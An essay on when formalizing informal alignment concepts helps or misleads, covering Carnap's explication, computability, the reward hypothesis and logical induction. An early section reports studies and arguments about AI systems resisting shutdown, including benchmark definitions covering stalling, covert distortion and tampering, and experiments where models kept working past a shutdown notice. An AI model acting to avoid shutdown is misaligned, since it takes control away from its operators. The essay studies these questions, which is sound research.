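# Premature formalization in AI alignment: when mathematics clarifies an informal idea and when it fixes the wrong one

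## What does it mean to formalize an alignment idea, and when is it premature?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend. Much of its vocabulary comes from ordinary language, such as "agent", "goal", "power", "deception" and "correction". Some researchers try to formalize these ideas, which means replacing or representing them with mathematical definitions exact enough to support proof or calculation. Formalization is premature when researchers commit to an exact definition before they understand the informal idea well enough to judge whether the definition fits.

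### One claim and the definitions it needs

The usual argument that a capable AI will resist being switched off starts from a system that behaves as if it were trying to achieve some goal. Staying on is useful for most goals because the system can't achieve them once it stops running. The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives roughly this argument, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of it: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

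Nobody can prove or refute this claim until someone defines its terms. The most common way to formalize "having a goal" is as maximizing expected utility. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. An agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest sum.

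With that definition, we can work through the coffee argument with arithmetic. Say a robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise, that the robot succeeds with probability 0.9 while it is running, and that its owner will press the off button with probability 0.2 before it can finish. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the button has an expected utility of 0.9, so the robot disables it. But this result depends on the utility function having no penalty for tampering with the button. With a penalty of 0.2, disabling the button has an expected utility of 0.7, so the robot leaves it alone.

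In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds the same gap in the general argument. Its premise is that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, preserving itself improves an agent's chances of achieving its goal. Proponents infer that such agents are likely to pursue self-preservation, and hence to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, and that some, such as respect for human preferences, could conflict with self-preservation. The inference therefore needs assumptions about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. He also notes that people use the argument to support worries about existential catastrophe, which would itself frustrate many goals. Thorstad is skeptical of the argument as it stands, but someone who finds it convincing would need to fill in the same assumptions before proving anything.

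"Resist" is harder to define than "goal". *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, defines "self-preservation" as conduct that blocks, stalls or undoes an attempt to shut the agent down, replace it, limit what it can do or retrain it. The term implies nothing about the agent's intent. It covers arguing or pleading, stalling, covert distortion and direct interference with the shutdown mechanism. An agent doesn't count as preserving itself if it only verifies the facts before acting, declines the entire exercise, or does every part of the job badly. The benchmark separately records whether the shutdown went ahead, because an agent can object and still comply.

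Leaving intent out of a definition changes which cases it covers. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions, and by that count three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment. It traces the behavior to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task, and reports that the behavior vanished when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first. The original runs count as resistance under a purely behavioral definition,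 but probably not under one that requires the agent to aim at its own survival.

Researchers differ over how a well-behaved AI system would respond to correction or shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described the problem in terms of corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. They wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, avoid deceiving their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as the system changes. In Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 version, the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the problem to specified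 circumstances, and drops the ban on causing a shutdown. So a system that notices it is malfunctioning and urges its operators to turn it off would violate Thornley's conditions but satisfy Thorstad's.

These choices can reverse a result. Thorstad lists the off-switch game, a mathematical model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, among the formal work that people cite against the view that shutdown is a hard problem. Zhang and colleagues cite the same model for the finding that an agent certain of its objective has an incentive to disable its switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. Both uses are fair, because whether the agent has that incentive depends on how certain it is of its objective, which the original English sentence leaves open.

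### Carnap's account of making a concept exact

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard description of this kind of work in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication, which means replacing an inexact concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). These can also be called the informal concept and its formal counterpart. Explication does not always involve mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which the International Astronomical Union defined in 2006 as a body that orbits the sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

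Before proposing any definition, Carnap wanted to clarify the concept informally, with examples of uses he meant to include and exclude. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue that skipping this step considerably held back a long debate over whether the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of logical consequence captures the "intuitive notion". John Etchemendy, the critic who reopened the debate, never made clear what that notion was.

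Carnap then set four requirements for the formal counterpart. It should be similar to the informal concept, by which he meant that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. It should be exact, with rules of use that connect it to a system of other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state many general laws or, for a logical concept, prove many theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

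The similarity requirement lets a formal concept depart from ordinary usage. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they contradicted a use of the everyday word that nobody had doubted. Carnap approved because the new concept supported more general statements about animals, so similarity and fruitfulness can conflict. But a formal concept can also depart too far from the informal one, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe two ways to measure the difference. A definition overgenerates if it covers things the informal concept does not, and undergenerates if it misses things the informal concept covers. Suppose someone defines resisting shutdown as any action that lowers the probability that the operator presses the off button. This definition overgenerates because a system that does its job well lowers that probability, and few people would call good work resistance. It also undergenerates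 because it misses a system that copies itself to another server and then lets the operator press the button.

Formalizing an idea sometimes reveals that it combines two concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* discusses Carnap's own example, the claim that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. This could mean that H is likely given the evidence, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that the evidence makes H more likely, so that P(H | E) > P(H). A test result that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 1% to 10% confirms it in the second sense but, with a threshold of 50%, not in the first. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's distinction removes the paradox because some of the assumptions hold for one sense and some for the other. Carnap himself sometimes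 conflated the two senses in his first edition.

Exactness comes in degrees. "Warm" is less exact than "warmer than", which is less exact than a temperature of 25 degrees. People can therefore formalize an idea in several rounds, using the formal counterpart from one round as the informal concept for the next. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace such a chain in ancient logic. Aristotle started from the debating practices of Plato's Academy and drew from them the rules of a question-and-answer game, then a general definition of a deductive argument, and then the formal system of the *Prior Analytics*, which modern logicians have restated in their own notation. Each step was more exact but covered fewer kinds of argument. The definition of a deductive argument excluded induction and analogy, which debaters used all the time, and the formal system kept only arguments with two premises and sentences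 of four fixed forms, such as "All A is B".

Tarski's definition of truth is a model case for this kind of work, and he held it to a stricter standard than Carnap's similarity. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), he required a definition to be formally correct and also materially adequate, meaning that it should "catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion". To be adequate, a definition of truth must imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if, and only if, snow is white". Anyone can check a proposed definition against that condition, whereas similarity is a matter of judgment and degree. Tarski accepted that giving an everyday word an exact meaning always involves some deviation from ordinary use.

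Alignment researchers have no test that good for most of their concepts. Soares and colleagues' four conditions for corrigibility come closest to such a test for shutdown, but they contain words such as "manipulate" and "deceive" that also need definitions.

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a more precise language exposes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his position was that no formal counterpart is the "correct" one, and the question is which is better for a given purpose. By that standard, a formal counterpart is adequate if it captures what mattered about the informal concept for the purpose at hand. Strawson's objection still partly applies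 in alignment, where the purpose is usually practical. A precise theorem about a different property is of little use to someone who wants to know whether operators could stop a dangerous system.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals, decisions and related concepts for use in AI alignment. Its questions include what makes something an agent, how a goal can be about the world and not merely about the agent's observations, and how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent. The field depends on formalization more than most because it has no agreed definitions to start from. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair writes that he and others are trying to understand a real phenomenon with almost exclusively mathematical methods, and are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He describes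 the work as not really mathematics and not really science. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) adds that, judging by the replies to Altair's essay, even what the field is does not seem well settled.

Altair's hope rests on a comparison with computer science. Once Alan Turing and others had a definition of computation that captured what engineers wanted to build, theorists could prove a great deal without checking the definition against machines again. A critical commenter on Altair's essay replies that computation may be almost unique in how neatly it formalizes, and that many equally intuitive ideas never got a clean definition. Nobody yet knows whether "agent" is like computation in this respect. If it is, an early definition has a fair chance of being roughly right, but if it isn't, researchers could prove many theorems about the wrong object.

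### Three ways to go wrong

Formalization is premature when researchers build on a definition as if they had already established that it fits, not simply when they write one down early. *In email to a friend, December 2 (2016)*, a short note on Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, makes this distinction. Lakatos followed roughly 150 years of work on Euler's formula for polyhedra (vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2) and showed that the modern definitions came out of attempts to understand the proof. On this view, tentative definitions are useful as scaffolding, but it is a mistake to make them too early or hold them too strongly.

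Premature formalization is easy to confuse with simple mistranslation. A formal text is faithful if it has the same meaning as the informal text it translates, and a formal statement that does not express the intended claim is a misformalization. Suppose a researcher wants to formalize a sensible idea, that the agent shuts down whenever the operator presses the button, but mistakenly defines "the operator presses the button" with a condition that can never be met. The formal statement is then true of every agent, including one that ignores the button, because there are no cases in which it could be false.

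A formal definition can also match the informal idea exactly and still be wrong for its purpose. For example, an agent could satisfy a definition of "shuts down when told to" by copying itself elsewhere before shutting down. If the purpose was to guarantee that operators can stop the agent, the definition is inadequate, and translating the English more carefully won't fix it. This kind of error is the main risk of premature formalization, because researchers who have not yet thought about copying have no reason to check for it.

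Suppose, finally, that everyone has noticed the problem of copies but keeps using the definition because existing theorems, software and benchmarks rely on it. This is lock-in, where a formal counterpart survives because switching is hard, even though a better one is available or could be found. Premature commitment makes lock-in more likely, but a field can also get stuck with a definition that was a reasonable choice at the time. The remedy for mistranslation is closer reading, and the remedy for inadequacy is more thought about the concept, while lock-in is largely a problem of incentives and coordination.

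### What a proof assistant can check

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, and readers don't have to search the argument for gaps. This check is possible because, in Tarski's account of a formalized language, the form of the expressions alone determines what counts as a sentence, an axiom or a valid step of inference. The software cannot establish faithfulness, because the formal file does not include the researcher's original English for comparison. It is even less able to establish adequacy, which involves comparing the formal statement with an informal concept. Dutilh Novaes and Reck, following the Carnap scholar A. W. Carus, conclude that the relation between the two can never be fully precise. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026)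 on autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical or technical prose into a formal language by an AI system, list "Is the formalization the same?" and the gap between informal and formal mathematics as separate challenges from making sure that the proof proves its theorem. Lean would accept without warning a correct proof of the empty statement about the off button, or of the repaired statement that overlooks copies.

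## How can making an idea precise improve it?

Mathematicians have sometimes become confident that a definition fits an informal concept, though no software can certify that it does. The best-known example is computability. People working from different starting points arrived at equivalent definitions, and later mathematicians could apply the results to problems in other fields. Making an idea precise can also reveal assumptions that a slogan hides, or show that several reasonable requirements conflict.

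### Computability

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. By the 1920s he wanted a broader procedure, one that would decide whether any given statement follows logically from a set of axioms. This is the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem. Someone who found such a procedure could present it without defining procedures in general, but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible procedure.

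A function is "effectively calculable", in the informal sense, if a person could work out its values by following fixed instructions, without insight or guesswork. One natural way to formalize this concept was as the class of primitive recursive functions, whose values are each calculated from earlier values by a simple kind of rule. But this class excludes some effectively calculable functions. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published one that anyone can calculate by rule, given enough time, but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

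In early 1934 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Kurt Gödel that the effectively calculable functions are the ones definable in the lambda calculus. In this notation, which Church had invented, every expression stands for a function, and calculating means substituting expressions into one another. Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He thought it might be better to write down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and work from those. That spring, in lectures at Princeton, he gave a different definition that built on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if a set of equations determines its values and each value follows from them by substituting numbers and replacing equals with equals. For example, the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 determine addition. Gödel wasn't convinced that this definition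 covered every calculable function either.

Church and his student Stephen Kleene then proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936), Church proposed that these are the effectively calculable functions, and argued that the agreement of two such different and equally natural definitions strengthened the case. He stated his thesis in terms of recursive functions, probably because Gödel had doubts about the lambda calculus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene counts Alan Turing's machines, also from 1936, as the third equivalent definition.

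The agreement is evidence because a definition that depended on an arbitrary feature of its notation would probably have disagreed with the others. But several definitions can agree and still leave out the same thing. Church, Kleene and Gödel were also in contact at Princeton, so their definitions were not fully independent. Turing worked more independently, as Church acknowledged in his *Review of On Computable Numbers with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1937). The philosopher Wilfried Sieg argues that the agreement is less compelling than people usually think.

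Turing added an argument that starts from the informal concept. He considered a person calculating with pencil and paper and worked out what they can do in a single step. The person can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. They can take in only a few symbols at a glance. Most people, for example, would have to count the digits to tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The person also has finitely many relevant states of mind, and each step changes a symbol or moves their attention a limited distance. A machine with a paper tape, a finite set of symbols and a finite set of internal states can reproduce every such step, and therefore the whole calculation.

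If Turing's premises about human calculators are right, his definition covers everything a person could calculate by following rules. It doesn't cover too much either, because a program for a Turing machine is a set of instructions that a person could follow without any ingenuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains. Church wrote in his review that Turing's version had the advantage of making the match with the ordinary notion of calculability "evident immediately". Gödel also came to accept it, though only much later, according to Szabo in *Human and Machine Computation*. In a postscript to his 1934 lectures, Gödel credited Turing's work with convincing him.

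Church and Turing both used their definitions to prove that no procedure solves the Entscheidungsproblem. Anyone who accepts Turing's thesis can also replace questions about effective methods in any branch of mathematics with questions about Turing machine programs. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that Hilbert's process for polynomial equations doesn't exist either. But people now also use the name "Church-Turing thesis" for less secure claims about physics and cognitive science that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "at best very distant relatives" of the original. Turing's premises concern a person following rules, so they don't rule out a physical device that could compute more.

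### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by sending it a number, the reward, as it acts. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximizing the expected total reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

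In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues studied which tasks a reward function can express. They treated a task as, for example, a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They proved that some tasks have no matching reward function if the reward can depend only on the agent's most recent experience (a "Markov" reward). In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues instead treated a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if it leads to a higher-ranked distribution. This definition alone removes some of Abel's counterexamples, which depended on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Bowling and colleagues then proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if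 and only if the goal satisfies five conditions.

The first two are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the goal ranks any two distributions, or treats them as equally good. It excludes goals that include incomparable values, and some philosophers believe justice and mercy are incomparable. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It excludes circular preferences.

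Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. This harmless-sounding condition excludes a common kind of engineering goal, maximizing one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible, as long as its average energy use stays within a budget. Plan A provides one trip and uses exactly the budget. Plan B provides three trips but goes one unit over, so the firm has to choose A. Then suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi follows the plan or stays parked, and parking provides no trips and uses one unit less than the budget. With B, the firm averages 1.5 trips and exactly meets the budget, while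 with A it averages 0.5 trips. The firm now prefers B, which violates independence.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. Suppose that no gain in speed could justify any added risk of a crash. Then a gamble between a fast, safe trip and a crash is worse than a slow, safe trip if the probability of a crash is above zero, and better if it is zero, so no probability makes the two equally good.

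These four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a utility function over whole histories. If we defined the reward for each step as the change in utility, the agent might need to remember its entire past to calculate it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. For each possible step t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that adding t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). This means that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where h is a history, t·h is that history with t added at the beginning, and r(t) is the reward for t. An early step can therefore make later events matter less, but it can't reverse their ranking.

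Many everyday goals violate this condition. Suppose a robot should water a plant exactly once in two days, and can't see whether the soil is wet. Watering on the second day is good if the robot didn't water on the first, and bad if it did. Some attitudes to risk cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it will choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. No reward based only on the latest step can express this goal, but a reward that also depends on a record of earlier steps can.

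Bowling and colleagues' theorem lets people argue about particular conditions instead of the slogan, although it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Another objection is that real people violate the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it. This distinction is fair, but the theorem still depends on the presumption that rational preferences can express everything people mean by goals. The current version of their work includes a Lean formalization of the main theorem, but the formalization cannot test that presumption.

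### Logical induction

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably say that it has a 10% chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from basic mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and it must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". An ideal probabilistic reasoner would therefore already be certain of the digit, along with every other provable fact. Real reasoners, including computers, have limited time and are often uncertain about what follows from what they know.

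It isn't obvious what a solution to this problem would look like. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collects 17 informal requirements for good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty, most of them from earlier literature. For example, a computer should be able to carry out the method, and its beliefs should become logically consistent in the limit. It should also approach certainty about a true general claim as it sees more of the individual cases. No method can satisfy all three of these requirements, though each sounds reasonable. *Logical Induction* gives up the one about general claims. As a result, a reasoner of the kind it describes, working from the standard axioms of arithmetic, never becomes certain that those axioms are free of contradiction, however many proofs it checks. Gödel had shown that this can't be proved from the axioms themselves.

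"Logical Induction" bases its own definition, the logical induction criterion, on an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement is a stock that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for each stock every day, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A slow process publishes proven statements over time. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, using strategies that a computer can work out efficiently. Here, "efficiently" means in polynomial time, so the time available on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

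Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 and makes 50 cents a day without risk from then on, so it exploits the reasoner. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents pays $5 for shares that are worth at least $10 in every consistent case.

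Garrabrant and colleagues also had to handle statements about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. So they required each trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

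The criterion in "Logical Induction" was designed to satisfy two of the 17 requirements, that a computer can carry out the method and that efficient traders can't exploit it. The paper then proves that ten more follow, which is strong evidence of what Carnap called fruitfulness. For example, a logical inductor's probability for any statement must settle down. The probability serves as a price, so if it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the reasoner by repeatedly buying low and selling high. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor learns to expect one of those outputs for each new input long before the program finishes running, even if there is no general proof of the pattern. It also learns to give a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a digit of π that is too hard to predict, and to trust its future beliefs more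 than its current ones.

The method also applies outside mathematics. If the "stocks" were statements about the pixels in a webcam image, a logical inductor would learn to predict the video.

This theory is far from a usable reasoner. Most of the guarantees apply only in the limit. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give is computable but far too slow to use, and it has no way to decide which questions deserve more thought. They also leave open how a reasoner should answer questions such as what would follow if a proven theorem were false, and how a new theory can gain support from old evidence, as general relativity did from known irregularities in Mercury's orbit. They claim that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning, which seems about right.

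### The case for formalizing alignment

Some researchers think that alignment needs definitions as good as Turing's. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth bases his argument on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good proxy once people optimize for it. In his story, a Soviet nail factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and a few heavy lumps when they rewarded total weight. An AI system trained to produce results that look good to people could go wrong in the same way while optimizing much harder.

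Wentworth argues that this outcome is avoidable because some definitions, which he calls True Names, continue to work under any amount of optimization. His example is an electronic device that leaks a radio signal, which an adversary might use to discover what is happening inside. Making the correlation between the radio signal and the internal signal zero isn't enough to prevent this. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio sends its square, the correlation is zero, yet the adversary can still tell whether the internal signal is 0. The engineer should instead require zero mutual information, which means that the adversary can learn nothing about the internal signal from the radio signal alone, however they analyze it.

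To find True Names for concepts such as "goal" and "optimization", Wentworth suggests comparing many instances of a concept and looking for a common mathematical structure. He would then test the definition by checking, with both proofs and experiments, whether systems that fit it also have the other properties people expect. He accepts that people sometimes succeed without this, as when cryptographers could see that the one-time pad, a simple cipher, was secure before anyone could prove it. But people also repeatedly got encryption wrong, and he thinks that with a powerful AI they might not discover a mistake until it was too late.

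A commenter on the essay found a gap even in his example. Suppose the device holds a secret bit, its power use is a random bit, and the radio sends 1 exactly when the two differ. The radio signal and the power use each have zero mutual information with the secret, but an adversary who measures both can work it out. The definition of mutual information is fine, but the engineer applied it to the wrong set of signals, and a True Name protects only against attacks that go through the quantities in the model.

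Another objection is that a finite sample can't confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replies that small errors do little harm. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility everywhere, then maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true utility, because the proxy is at most ε too high for the chosen option and at most ε too low for the best one. Goodhart's law causes serious trouble when a proxy is accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere. This is a good reply, but it means researchers have to know how a definition behaves in situations they haven't seen.

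Orthogonal, an alignment research organization that launched in 2023, relies even more on formalization. It plans to write a goal entirely in mathematics, then design an AI that takes this goal as input and chooses actions to pursue it. Orthogonal objects to goals that refer to concepts inside an AI's learned model of the world, because those concepts may change as the AI learns. A mathematical goal would avoid this problem because it would contain no words for the AI to reinterpret. But the goal's adequacy would be critical, since a powerful AI would pursue a badly chosen formal goal just as exactly as a good one. Orthogonal considers a goal good if an oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when given it. It expects the plan to fail in most possible futures but considers it the best available.

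Wentworth's argument shows at most that robust definitions are possible, not that one exists for "agent" or "human values". The critic of Altair's essay who doubts that agency will formalize as neatly as computation also points to a selection effect. People hear about abstract mathematics that later proved useful, such as the theory of computation, because those stories are interesting, but they rarely hear about the many elegant theories that never applied to anything. The three cases above are subject to the same bias, since people remember them largely because they worked.

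Another commenter replied that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few successes of abstract thinking, such as information theory and Turing machines, were valuable enough to justify many failures. The critic answered that a failed experiment at least tells researchers to drop an idea, whereas a mathematical framework that makes no contact with observation can survive indefinitely. I find that answer persuasive

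 only in part, because experiments are not the only way to test a definition. Computability had a good supply of test cases without them. Anyone could refute a proposed definition by finding a function that people can calculate but that the definition leaves out, as Ackermann's function does for the primitive recursive functions. Agency has fewer cases that everyone accepts. Researchers can disagree about whether a thermostat, a company or a language model is an agent, so a result that one of them takes as a counterexample may be an acceptable consequence to another.

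## How does a formal model lock in the wrong abstraction?

Without agreed examples of agents, researchers have little to keep a definition close to the ordinary concept. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a conflict between staying close to a concept and adding to it, which they call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formal counterpart must resemble the informal concept, or it defines something else. It must also show people something the informal concept didn't, or they gain nothing from it. These requirements conflict because a definition that teaches people a lot has moved away from what they already thought.

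C. H. Langford raised a similar puzzle about philosophical analysis in 1942. A correct analysis of a concept seemingly must mean the same as the concept, so it tells us nothing new, while an analysis that tells us something new must mean something else, so it is incorrect. Carnap knew of this puzzle and avoided it by asking only that the analysis be similar to the original concept. Dutilh Novaes and Reck go further, arguing that the mismatch is the source of the new knowledge. "Trade-off" might be a better word than "paradox", since a definition can have some of each virtue, but they rejected it as too weak.

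A formal model can be useful even when it departs far from the informal judgment it replaces, as two simple statistical formulas show. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicts the quality of a Bordeaux vintage from the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the previous winter's rainfall. His formula ignores everything experts notice when they smell and taste the young wine, yet it forecasts later prices with more than 90% accuracy, much better than the prices of the young wines do. Another formula uses a personality questionnaire to judge whether a psychiatric patient is neurotic or psychotic. It is right in 70% of cases, compared with 55% to 67% for experts. People can see that both formulas improve on expert judgment by comparing the predictions with what happened later. Someone who redefines "agent" rarely has such outcomes to check the new definition against.

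Strawson's objection that an exact replacement changes the subject is therefore harder to answer in alignment than in the wine trade. Carnap replied by appealing to the purposes a concept serves, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck note that this requires a firm grasp of those purposes. The zoologists who redefined "fish" had that grasp, but someone who formalizes a concept prematurely doesn't yet know what people need from it.

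### Why a poor definition stays in use

Two mathematicians wrote polemics about how formalization goes wrong. Jacob Schwartz's *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science* (1962), quoted at length in Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019), is about physics and the social sciences. Rota's *The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics upon Philosophy* (1991) attacks philosophers who imitate mathematical methods. Neither essay measures how often the problem occurs, so they are better evidence of how it happens than of how common it is. Together they describe at least five mechanisms.

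Researchers tend to choose definitions that they can prove things about. According to Rota, mathematicians pretend that their definitions are arbitrary, but they first decide which theorems ought to be true and then choose definitions that make those theorems provable. This works in mathematics, and it resembles what Lakatos described for polyhedra. But a definition of "agent" also has to fit real systems. A button with two states is much easier to prove something about than operators whom a system gradually talks out of wanting to press it. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness can hide the problem, because he counted theorems as a sign of a good concept, and a definition may support many theorems only because it leaves out the difficult part. Schwartz thought that mathematical technique goes far only when a problem has simple essentials and the mathematician starts close to them. Economists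 are also tempted to prefer tractable work.

Researchers also usually keep the everyday word for the concept they have defined, and readers carry over its everyday meaning. Rota's example is "truth". He argues that logic succeeded as a branch of mathematics by giving up its philosophical claims but kept its philosophical vocabulary, which misled philosophers into thinking that its theorems were about truth in their sense. He compares their use of logical symbols to paying for groceries with Monopoly money. Corfield (2008) reports in *Pernicious Symbolization* that the essay upset a number of analytic philosophers, though Gilbert Ryle, an analytic philosopher himself, had objected to the same habit. Rota's criticism is unfair to Tarski, who stated a condition that ties his definition of truth to the ordinary word.

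The criticism is fairer where nobody has done that work. Using the earlier, overly broad definition of resisting shutdown, someone could prove that useful systems resist shutdown. The theorem would only mean that operators are less likely to switch off useful systems, but it sounds alarming until a reader replaces the term with its definition.

A proof can also make people trust assumptions that it doesn't test. Schwartz wrote that mathematics will elaborate any idea, good or bad, and that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad". For example, readers take a theory more seriously if it gives someone an occasion to use a fixed-point theorem. He contrasted this with how physicists treat the Schrödinger equation for the hydrogen atom. The equation takes considerable mathematical effort to solve, but it leaves out spin, magnetic and relativistic effects, and even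 the corrected equation approximates a deeper theory that physicists don't fully understand. A good physicist remembers the missing terms and doesn't take the technical details too seriously. A commenter on Uneasy Money objects that the fault lies with people who forget their assumptions, not with mathematics. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the effect. A proof assistant may even strengthen it by removing doubts about the steps of a proof without testing the assumptions.

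People tend to stop discussing what a definition omits. Schwartz thought that the effort of applying a theorem fixes a theory's point of view in people's minds and makes them overlook anything that isn't a variable in it. He quoted John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that we can keep the necessary qualifications "at the back of our heads" when we use ordinary language, but not when we use pages of algebra that assume the complications away. In Rota's account, philosophers excluded problems deliberately. When a traditional question resisted exact treatment, they called it meaningless or "purely psychological" and left it to psychologists, who didn't intend to work on it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further and claims that some models leave their users understanding less.

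Finally, a definition becomes hard to replace once students have learned it and tools and later theorems depend on it. Rota complained that philosophy departments had replaced their graduate requirements in languages and the history of philosophy with compulsory courses in mathematical logic. A department that does this for a generation will have few people left who can teach the alternative.

Economists have studied this last mechanism in much more detail than the others. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge there and kept it for steam railways, although most later engineers have favored something wider. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because railways replace track and trains at different times, so each new part has to fit the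 old ones. Each line also benefits from matching its neighbors. Definitions can persist for similar reasons. A new theorem has to use the same definition as the lemmas it depends on, and a new benchmark is more useful if its results are comparable with earlier ones.

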